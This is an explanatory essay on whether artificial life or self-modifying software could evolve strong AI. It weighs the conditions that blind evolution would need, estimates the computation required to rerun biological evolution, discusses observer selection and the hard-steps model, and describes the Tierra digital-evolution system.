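# Could artificial life or self-modifying software lead to strong AI?

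## The claim and the five conditions it turns on

Artificial life, or alife, is the study of lifelike processes such as self-copying and evolution in software, hardware or chemistry. Only the software kind matters here. The computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field in 1986. Most alife programs work from the bottom up. A researcher writes some small pieces of code and some rules of competition, runs them, and observes what emerges. Natural evolution began with simple things that copied themselves and eventually produced people. Could a similar process in a computer, either in a laboratory or by accident on the internet, produce strong AI, meaning a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level across nearly all cognitive tasks?

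Some writers on AI put the chance at effectively zero. One commenter made their case briefly in an online exchange about an essay by the blogger Isaac Lewis, who had argued that an intelligent system must have goals and had traced such goals back to the evolution of living things. The commenter replied that evolving a mind from scratch takes an astronomical amount of computation, that the smallest viable intelligence is far larger than a computer virus, and that humans, who are already intelligent, can design a thinking machine without evolution.

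Unlike the other two points, the one about human designers concerns which approach would reach strong AI first, not whether evolution in software would work. Lewis himself withdrew the essay's ideas in May 2014, writing that he had got carried away with evolution and self-organisation, though he still found them an interesting framework. His change of mind does little to settle the question, and others still hold related views. For example, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, begins his account of intelligence with the origin of life in an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab.

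In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) makes the sceptics' case more fully. He surveyed half a century of attempts to breed programs and found no case in which anyone had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He set a low bar for "non-trivial", counting any program that an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write.

### Terms

The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for a different thesis, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Nothing here depends on that thesis, and a machine could meet the definition above without being conscious. A program that could take over a chemist's job and then a tax lawyer's, and learn most other mental work equally well, would be strong AI, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012)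 uses nearly the same definition, and adds that a uniformly human-level machine is unlikely because software already outperforms people in many fields.

A self-replicator is a program that produces a working copy of itself when run, such as a worm that sends itself from one machine to the next. Self-modifying software is any program that changes its own code, whether at random, by fixed rules or by deliberate redesign. For example, a virus that re-encrypts its own body at each infection to evade scanners modifies itself by a fixed rule, but this does not make it more intelligent. A competent programmer can write a self-copying or self-altering program in an afternoon, so having either property is weak evidence that a program will lead to strong AI.

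Selection could make copying produce improvement. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* describes a toy demonstration from the biologist Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker*. His program starts with 28 random characters, copies the string many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and repeats. It reached the phrase in 43 rounds. Typing at random would take far longer than the age of the universe, because 27 possible characters in each place give about 10^40 strings.

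That example has all the elements of evolution. Copying errors supply variation. There is heredity because each copy resembles its parent, including the parent's errors. Keeping the copy closest to the phrase is selection, and the score for closeness is a fitness function, which determines which variants get copied. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated conditions of this kind for natural selection. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *the selfish machine*, calls them the bare minimum because real cases differ widely in how faithfully they copy and how smoothly success changes with each small alteration.

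Dawkins had typed in the target phrase himself, but nature has no target. When a drug kills most of the bacteria in a patient and a few resistant ones multiply, the drug selects for resistance, and no one has to intend it. Software experiments can run with or without a preset goal. *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* describes genetic algorithms, in which strings of information go through cycles of scoring, copying and mutation and grow fitter for a goal that the experimenter sets. In digital evolution, self-replicating programs have to survive mutations and competition from other programs. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* presents this as the more natural of the two settings.

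The Weasel program also stops once it produces the target phrase, because nothing is left to improve. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and more complex forms. The standard example is life on Earth, which after about four billion years includes an estimated 10^12 species of microbe alone.

### Three routes to a thinking program

"Could evolution in software lead to strong AI?" combines three questions, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering one and applying that answer to all three.

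Unintended emergence means general intelligence arising in software that nobody built for that purpose, for example if the internet woke up or a virus mutated until it could reason. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he was asked about the internet waking up in half of his interviews. His post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) lists the idea among several ways of hoping for AI without understanding it. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* leaves the matter open: "I don't know, and neither does anyone else."

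On the route of deliberate blind evolution, people run random variation and selection in order to obtain intelligence. This too is on Yudkowsky's list, but he grants that it would eventually work, even if it took a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. He makes no such concession for the internet. (His list is not infallible. He also withheld the concession from a supercomputer running the best available neural networks, which is roughly how today's leading systems came about.)

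The two routes differ in which programs get copied. A computer virus spreads if it hides well, and an ability to do algebra would not help it spread. An experimenter can choose to copy only the programs that pass a series of reasoning tests, each a little harder than the last. Shulman and Bostrom list other inefficiencies of natural evolution that an engineer could avoid, such as selection driven by arms races between parasites and immune systems. So someone can think it absurd that a virus could ever reason and still expect a large enough breeding experiment to succeed.

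In guided evolution, a person or a trained model proposes changes, and tests select among them. Yampolskiy cites, for another purpose, a system called AI Programmer, which Becker and Gottschlich built to breed programs by mutation and selection. It needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters, and 6,057,200 generations for "I love all humans". A student in the first week of a programming course can write a program that prints that sentence on the first attempt, as can a language model, and it would pass the same test. The difficulty that nearly defeats blind search is absent when the proposals come from something that understands the task. Printing a sentence is a toy problem, and it doesn't show whether informed proposals can lead to strong AI, but the failure of blind search is no evidence that they can't. However, guided evolution starts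 with intelligence already involved, which makes it closer to the engineers' shortcut in the sceptic's case than to anything that happened in nature.

One route can also lead to another. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses the contrast between breeding and going feral. Software might first be bred, if people develop it for its abilities, and then go feral, if it later copies itself unattended.

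### The five conditions

For blind evolution to produce general intelligence in software, at least these have to hold:

1. Self-copying. Something must make copies, or an improvement dies with the program in which it arose. A self-replicator does this for itself; in a genetic algorithm the experimenter's software does it, which serves equally well.
2. Variation that does not destroy function. Enough of the random changes must leave a program that still runs, and a few must make it better. How often this happens is a system's evolvability.
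3. Complexity that keeps growing. The process has to go on building on its earlier results, because a mind is a very long way from the first thing that copies itself. A minimum size for intelligence is an obstacle only if growth stops short of it.
4. Selection that rewards general cognition. Programs that reason better across many kinds of problem must leave more copies than programs that don't.
5. Enough computation. The machines must be able to run as many trials as the search turns out to need.

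Ordinary code does badly on variation, because changing one random character of a typical program will probably stop it from running. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy quotes a review of genetic programming (breeding programs by selection), according to which computer code is less robust than genetic code and no evolved program had more than two nested loops. He concludes that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, so a search that relies on small improvements has no gradual path to follow. This is a serious objection to evolving programs in the languages people normally use, but it has less force against languages designed to tolerate mutation, which alife researchers have created.

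*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) reports that there is no single test for continued growth. It distinguishes four things that a system might go on producing: interesting new entities and interactions, greater evolvability, major transitions (in which separate replicators merge into a larger one, as cells did in forming animals), and new meanings. The new entities have to be interesting because endless novelty can be trivial. One model the paper discusses, by Hintze, produces new entities without end, but they are all statistically much alike. Growth can also be real but too slow. In Geb, an alife world built by Alastair Channon, the greatest complexity of any individual rose with the logarithm of the world's size and of the number of neurons each creature was allowed. Under that rule, each further increase of the same size requires doubling both,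 so the available computation limits growth.

On selection, Yampolskiy thinks simulated environments are not too simple, since the internet is highly complex and already contains self-modifying viruses. But this condition requires an environment that favors intelligence, and a complex one may not. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence has disadvantages, including energy use and slow maturation, and that short-lived organisms have little time to benefit from learning. So even in nature, selection favored intelligence only in some environments.

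Yampolskiy concludes that computation is the biggest barrier. By Shulman and Bostrom's rough estimate, replaying the evolution of nervous systems within a year would also take far more computing power than any computer had in 2012, though they allowed that clever shortcuts might reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude.

If any one condition fails, the blind routes are blocked, because the other four cannot make up for it. More computing power does not help if every mutant crashes. Without a reward for reasoning, perfect copying and endless growth produce ever more elaborate parasites. The chance that all five conditions hold cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, so if four are 90% likely and the fifth is one in a billion, the chance of all five is at most one in a billion. The sceptic therefore needs to establish only one failure, while the other side has to make all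 five plausible together. Even that would not guarantee success, since according to Packard and colleagues nobody fully understands what made biological evolution so productive. Guided evolution is not constrained in this way, because a designer can repair a broken variant or write in one step a change that mutation would never reach.

### What "effectively zero" would have to mean

A claim about the probability of unintended emergence needs a number and a period. Suppose the chance were one in a million per year. Over a century that comes to about one in ten thousand, but over a million years it comes to about 63%. The number of places where emergence could happen matters just as much. If each of ten billion connected devices had one chance in a trillion per year, the yearly total would be 1%, and the odds over a century would be better than even. A claim specific enough to argue about might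 be that the probability of strong AI arising anywhere by unintended emergence before 2100 is below one in a million.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a "Hard Intelligence" scenario in which evolution reaches human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. If the odds in software were anything like that, no realistic number of machines or years would make a difference. They offer the scenario as a hypothesis to test against the evidence, not as an estimate.

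The track record does not establish the missing probability either. Fred Cohen formally defined the computer virus in 1983, and no virus has shown any sign of general intelligence in the 43 years since. If the yearly chance of that happening had been constant, 43 years without a case would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance above about 7% a year. Justifying an estimate near one in a million would require an argument about mechanism that shows which of the five conditions a given kind of software fails to meet, and by how much.

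## Biological evolution: the one process known to have produced general intelligence

Life on Earth has met all five conditions together. Cells copy themselves, and many mutations leave an organism alive. Bodies and brains became more complex over billions of years, and in some lineages the better reasoners left more offspring. The trials took place across a whole planet. General intelligence has therefore emerged without anyone intending it at least once, in chemistry.

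Several writers go further and treat human evolution as a reason to expect strong AI soon. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had demonstrated long before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too before long.

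Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that this reasoning conflates. Both start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence and the assumption that this was "non-hard". Shulman and Bostrom use the term to mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence.

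The argument from problem difficulty has two further premises. The first is that if human intelligence was non-hard for evolution to produce, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build. The second is that if it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before long. The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead adds the premise that, before long, people will be able to run genetic algorithms fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed on the way to human intelligence.

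In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman offers some support for the step from evolution to engineers by comparing how the two search. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, but it only tries random changes close to what already works. People have theory, planning and foresight, which gave them fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all hard for evolution to create. If people search better, anything evolution managed should be no harder for them. However, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, confidence in engineers has to come from evidence about engineers. Enough of that evidence would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary, since such engineers could solve even problems that evolution can't.

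The argument from evolutionary algorithms is a claim about deliberate blind evolution. It also has the advantage that a rough calculation can test it.

### How much computing evolution did

Two units are easy to confuse here. FLOP counts arithmetic operations in total, and FLOPS counts them per second.

Shulman and Bostrom count only the period since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. A computer runs on electricity from the grid, so its designers have no need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They also count neurons rather than animals, because the expensive part of breeding a mind is testing each candidate, which plausibly means running its brain. Their estimate has three steps:

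1. Neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each of them the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because many small insects may have only a few thousand, makes 10^24. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans before farming contributed fewer than 10^18.
2. Cost per neuron. The simplest models of a neuron need about 1,000 FLOPS. A model that reproduces its electrical behaviour realistically needs 1.2 million, and a still more detailed one needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much again. In the other direction, models that lump many neurons together cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple ones.
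3. Time. Squeezing a billion years into a one-year run multiplies everything by 10^9.

The published result is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The high end follows from the inputs, since 10^25 × (1.2 × 10^6) × 10^4 × 10^9 is about 10^44. The low end appears to be a mistake. The least demanding neuron model on the list needs 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 FLOPS, which gives 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34. At 10^31, each neuron would perform only one arithmetic operation every 17 minutes of simulated time, and the paper doesn't explain the missing factor of a thousand.

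The correction slightly strengthens the paper's conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, reached 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a century of such progress would not close the gap. That is barely true for their published low end of 10^31 FLOPS, which would take almost exactly a century to reach at that pace. Reaching the corrected low end of 10^34 would take about 120 years.

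AI developers usually report the total computation for a training run, so these rates need converting. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a one-year run would take 3 × 10^41 FLOP at the corrected low end of 10^34 FLOPS and 3 × 10^51 FLOP at the high end of 10^44 FLOPS. The published low end would come to 3 × 10^38 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Repeating evolution at the corrected low end would take about 600 trillion times as much. A run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's would still be too small by a factor of about 6 trillion.

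### Cotra's estimate and its critics

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on when the computing for "transformative" AI would become affordable. She defined this as software with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, and the largest was the computation in all animal brains since neurons first appeared. Her figures describe a world of tiny worms. About 10^21 animals are alive at a time, the average one performs as much computation as a nematode, roughly 10^4 FLOPS, and this has gone on for about 10^16 seconds:

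10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

This is close to the 3 × 10^41 that follows from the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but partly by coincidence. Both calculations put the planet's total brain activity at about 10^25 FLOPS, one based on worms and the other on insects, assuming the lowest possible compute per neuron. With the simple neuron model, at 1,000 FLOPS per neuron, insects alone would bring the total to nearly 10^44.

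Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast and treated it as a soft upper bound. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that her forecast, which centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, and places the current debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s. This change concerns when strong AI will arrive by any method, and does not reduce the computation needed to rerun evolution.

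The blogger Meandering Moose, in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, thinks that Cotra's neuron-based bound may be vastly understated, since DNA is what changes in evolution and most of what happens in an organism happens outside its brain. He instead estimates the computation needed to simulate atoms. He takes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to account for other life and the environment, assumes one operation per atom per second, and gets 10^60 FLOP for a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, object that one operation is far too few for an atom, that the factor of a million seems arbitrary, and that many of those atoms had no bearing on intelligence. The first error makes the figure too low and the last makes it too high, so it is not a reliable upper or lower bound.

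Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* reproduces a gene-based count of operations that Yampolskiy cites. If cells transcribed all the DNA in the biosphere at 30 letters a second, they would perform about 10^39 operations per second, or 3 × 10^55 over a billion years. However, copying a letter of DNA is not the same kind of operation as multiplying two numbers.

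The forecaster Ege Erdil started from energy instead. He divided Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, by Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. This gives about 10^47 erasures a year. He then reduced the figure by factors of ten because each FLOP involves many erasures, real physical systems are inefficient, some of the energy played no part in evolution, and the warmth of the Earth's surface raises the minimum. He arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a real brain and of a real human body, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 respectively.

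These last two figures are close to Cotra's, but they limit how much computing nature could have done with its energy. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, a computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used.

The two ends of the range from 10^40 to 10^60 therefore estimate different quantities. The atomic figure is the computation needed to replay evolutionary history in detail, and the neural figure is the computation needed to simulate neural activity alone. Someone trying to evolve a mind would want to simulate as little of the history as possible, and the disagreement is about how little would be enough.

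### Does the world cost more than the brains?

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment that brains respond to. A computer training AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go, has to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Similarly, a computer repeating evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings. Sempere thinks the omission could make the total too low by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but he does not know how many.

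Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the computation needed for two environments that he mentions. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years takes about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running the hardware for one detailed simulation of the atmosphere takes about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible compared with 10^41. But a single Minecraft world doesn't contain a planet's worth of animals that eat and compete with each other.

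A reader of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered simulating the environment of a whole planet. If the brains take 10^25 FLOPS, the environment could take another 4 × 10^24 without noticeably changing the estimate. That is nearly 10^12 FLOPS for every 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, or roughly one high-end graphics card per square, which could be enough for fairly detailed physics. Dividing the same amount of computation among 10^21 worms leaves each with only a few thousand FLOPS, and giving every worm its own graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude.

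The answer therefore depends on which creatures need detailed surroundings. The reader who made the calculation thought that the worms hardly mattered and that one graphics card per human-sized creature would probably be enough. Another reader pointed out that simple organisms solve hard problems without neurons, for example in their immune systems, and that dividing the computation between brains and environment obscures this. Cotra had observed that programs that play video games use about as much computing as the games themselves, and thought it likely, though not certain, that brains would account for most of the computing.

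Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. A designer could build an artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning and leaves out most of the physics. They also consider putting the creatures in robot bodies and using the real world as the environment, but robots operate in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

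Nobody has identified the simplest world that would produce general intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the problem and made little progress. They also noted that an estimate for a smaller, simpler world is a guess about what might work rather than an estimate of what evolution did, and the evolutionary record offers much less support for it.

### What natural selection wastes

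Natural selection is not directed toward intelligence, and the drawbacks of a better brain can weaken selection for one. Useful changes to the brain then spread slowly, which delays later changes that build on them. Much of evolution also went into developing things that an engineer does not have to develop, such as the molecules that supply a cell with energy.

Evolution searched inefficiently even where intelligence was an advantage. Populations can settle on a design that is better than all similar designs but worse than a more distant one, while an engineer who noticed this could move the search elsewhere. Mutations that have killed their carriers millions of times keep occurring. Natural selection also makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, calculates which small changes will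 help. Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on how many trials a search needs. Luck also strongly affects which animals survive. A clever animal may die in a flood, but a designed test could measure its clever behaviour directly.

Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, an engineer who avoided all this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The table applies those reductions to three versions of their estimate and gives the results in total FLOP for a one-year run.

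| Cost of a neuron | No savings | 5 orders | 10 orders | 25 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest (corrected low end) | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Simple model | 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^19 |
| Most detailed (high end) | 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^46 | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^26 |

With savings of 25 orders of magnitude, even the most detailed simulation of evolution would need less computation than training Grok 4 did. The least demanding simulation would take about eight hours on one graphics card running at 10^12 FLOPS. That is hard to believe, because researchers have run evolutionary searches on far better hardware for years without producing general intelligence.

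Reducing the computation by 10 orders of magnitude would leave the least demanding version at 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a common estimate, a year at that site would supply roughly 5 × 10^28 FLOP, several hundred times less than needed. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap would close in about four years.

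With savings of only five orders of magnitude, the search is far out of reach. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed. Their caution seems right, since the argument leaves the size of the savings uncertain by more than ten orders of magnitude. The computation condition is therefore undecided for deliberate blind evolution.

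Unintended emergence would lack these savings, because they come from someone choosing the tests and the environment. If ten billion connected devices each devoted 10^12 FLOPS to the accidental evolution of programs, and did nothing else, they would take about 300 billion years to reach Cotra's 10^41 operations. This doesn't rule out unintended emergence, since programs on the internet may not need to simulate anything like neurons. But anyone who expects it has to explain why an undirected process would need so much less computation than biological evolution, the only process known to have worked.

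### Would evolution do it again?

All these estimates assume that one rerun of Earth's history would be enough, but it may not be. In Shulman and Bostrom's "Hard Intelligence" scenario, evolution produces intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets. Observers could not distinguish this scenario from one in which most planets succeed by studying their own origins, because in both cases they would find that evolution produced their ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist.

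Shulman illustrates the observer selection effect with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, but people could have evolved on a planet without it, so finding it here is fair evidence that sonar is not ridiculously hard to evolve. Finding intelligence here does not support the same conclusion, because nobody could have evolved on a planet without intelligence. *Observer selection effects* lists coincidences that human existence may have depended on, including a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets, and an unlikely chemical accident that produced cells. Any intelligent species could find similar coincidences in its own past, however rare such species are.

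If the hard scenario were true, none of the savings in the table would matter. The assumption that intelligence was not hard to evolve therefore needs its own evidence, and how to weigh that evidence depends on an unsettled question about probability.

The two leading positions in that dispute are the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers called the reference class. Under SIA, you should also treat your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

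With SSA alone, heads and tails start out equally likely. Under heads, everyone created is in the first ten rooms, but under tails only one person in a hundred is, so learning that one's room is among the first ten raises the probability of heads to 1 ÷ (1 + 1/100), or 100/101. SIA first makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the room number then returns the odds to even.

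Applied to evolution, SIA decisively favours an easy path to intelligence. Such a path would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as the hard scenario, so SIA raises its relative odds by the same factor. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the easy path would remain far more probable. SIA doesn't favour the easiest path imaginable, though. If intelligence evolved very quickly, few observers would find that it had taken billions of years, and early civilisations might have colonised the Earth before humans appeared.

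Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such strong empirical conclusions from almost no data. SIA also requires anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves to become certain of it. Someone who accepts these results can treat as secure the premise that intelligence is not hard to evolve. Everyone else has to examine the evolutionary record, which under SSA is informative only where the selection effect does not distort it.

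### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The obvious place to look for evidence of how easily intelligence evolves is in traits that evolved outside the human line, because human observers require intelligence only in their own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. The crow line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

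Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar abilities, makes it unlikely that getting from a simple nervous system to the abilities of a crow took extraordinary luck. That stretch is probably the most relevant to AI, since engineers already have computers and do not have to evolve cells or bodies.

Shulman, however, lists three readings of the evidence. Human-level intelligence may follow fairly easily from that early worm. Or there may be a hard step between the intelligence of crows, octopuses and chimpanzees and that of humans. Or the worm's neurons may already have been a lucky design, unusually easy to extend, that every clever animal since has inherited. Eyes show how this could happen. They evolved many times in very different forms, but all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor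 already had.

The absence of a second human-level species does not necessarily mean that a step near the end was hard, because the first such species on any planet may usually prevent a second. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people have caused mass extinctions and are firmly established as the dominant tool-user. The animal evidence rules out several ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but it does not show whether the last part of the path or the origin of neurons was hard.

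### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that evolution needs, on average, far longer than a star's lifetime to produce intelligence. On Earth, intelligent life took about half of the Sun's lifetime to appear. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so the average time is unlikely to be close to that lifetime. If it were far shorter, intelligence should have appeared much earlier on Earth. If it is far longer, most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

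He explained the delay by "hard steps", essential stages of evolution that his later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines as "against the odds within the allowed time".

The economist Robin Hanson compared such steps to locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the attempts that succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, a fraction of an hour each. The same would be true of a lock that normally takes a million years. The time left over after the last lock is also about as long as each hard lock takes.

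The timing of human evolution limits the likely number of hard steps. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to t^n, so if planets stay habitable for a period T, a fraction (t/T)^n of those that ever succeed will have done so by time t. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would be at least that early. With seven steps the figure is 0.8^7, or 21%, which matches the result Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson's model. With twenty it is about 1%, and with a thousand around 10^-97.

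If the model is right, it rules out thousands of lucky accidents spread through our history. It also implies that no more than one hard step is likely in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, because hard steps in successful runs tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart. But we can infer little from the number of steps about how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 fits Earth's timing as well as a mildly hard one does. The model can also miss dead ends. If most planets quickly evolve a nervous system that works but cannot scale up, and this first design prevents later ones from evolving, few planets will reach human-level intelligence, and the timing on those few will look normal.

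*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether any hard steps exist. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened once, and they are spaced roughly evenly through Earth's history, about 840 million years apart on average, much as Carter's model predicts.

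Something that happened once was not necessarily improbable, because other cases may have died out without trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have identified them as a second case.

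The first lineage to evolve a trait can also prevent others from evolving it. Established photosynthesisers could outcompete any newcomer whose photosynthesis did not yet work well, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life began. Humans may likewise have outcompeted the Neanderthals. Mills and colleagues, discussing whether human intelligence is unique, note that tool use, problem solving and learning from others also appear in other animals.

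Mills and colleagues also offer a reason why humans arrived late, though Carter had said such a reason was hard to imagine. The early Earth may have been unable to support complex animals. If each stage of evolution had to wait for changes such as the build-up of atmospheric oxygen, then geological change determined the timing, and intelligence might evolve fairly readily once conditions allow. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have falsified. If they are right, much of the four billion years was spent waiting for the environment to change, and a simulation could skip that delay.

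The dispute affects how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. Erdil argued that hard steps probably raise the requirement by no more than six orders of magnitude, even though Hanson's median scenario has only one expanding civilisation for every 10^20 planets. His reason is that one long run is far more useful than many short ones, so the rerun would not need to simulate 10^20 Earths. By the formula above, with six hard steps, running a single planet about 2,000 times longer raises its chance of success by a factor of nearly 10^20. On Erdil's figures, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP could rise to as much as 10^47. If there were no hard steps, the estimate would stay at 10^41.

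## Tierra and Avida: digital organisms that evolve and then level off

Since the early 1990s, researchers have run evolution on a small scale in software that simulates no neurons, bodies or chemistry. The digital organisms are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a simulated computer. The two best-known systems are Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware, and Avida, which Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began at Caltech in 1993. In both, programs evolved abilities that nobody had written, but evolution levelled off, and researchers still disagree about why.

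### Code that survives mutation

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, called ordinary machine code "brittle" because almost none of the possible programs in it work. Machine code consists of the instructions that a processor carries out directly, and much of its brittleness comes from the numbers in those instructions. An instruction to jump to another part of a program usually contains the exact address of its target. If a mutation alters the address, the program jumps to the wrong place. If a mutation inserts an extra instruction, everything after it shifts by one, and addresses that were correct become wrong.

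Numbers within instructions also make the language enormous. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray points out that a processor with 32-bit instructions effectively has 2^32 (about four billion) of them, however few basic operations it offers. DNA has only 64 three-letter "words", which cells translate into 20 amino acids.

Tierra's language has 32 instructions and no numbers. Each instruction is encoded in five bits, which can form exactly 32 patterns, so flipping a bit always turns one valid instruction into another. A program has to build any number it uses. To make 4, for example, it can start from 0, flip the lowest bit to get 1, and double the result twice.

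Ray based his solution to the address problem on proteins, which find each other by matching shapes rather than by location. In Tierra, a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction follows each jump. If the pattern is 0001, the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest 1110 and continues from there. An extra instruction in between doesn't change where the jump lands. If the system finds no match, it ignores the jump and the program continues.

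Tierra therefore meets the condition that variation must not destroy function, but only because a person designed its language to do so. Ray also used a simulated computer for safety. Programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate, but a Tierran program is only data to the real machine and cannot run outside the simulation.

### One generation in Tierra

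Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand, although self-replicators can also arise from random code. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself. He placed one ancestor in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup. A generation then goes as follows:

1. The program looks for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to find its length.
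2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time.
3. It divides. The offspring gets a simulated processor of its own, and the parent starts on another copy. The ancestor needs 839 steps for its first copy and 813 for each later one.
4. The system gives each program in the soup a short turn on the real processor, one after another.
5. Once the soup is 80% full, with about 375 programs in it, a routine called the reaper starts to delete programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. Programs that make errors move up the queue and so tend to die sooner, but even a faultless program becomes more likely to die as it ages.

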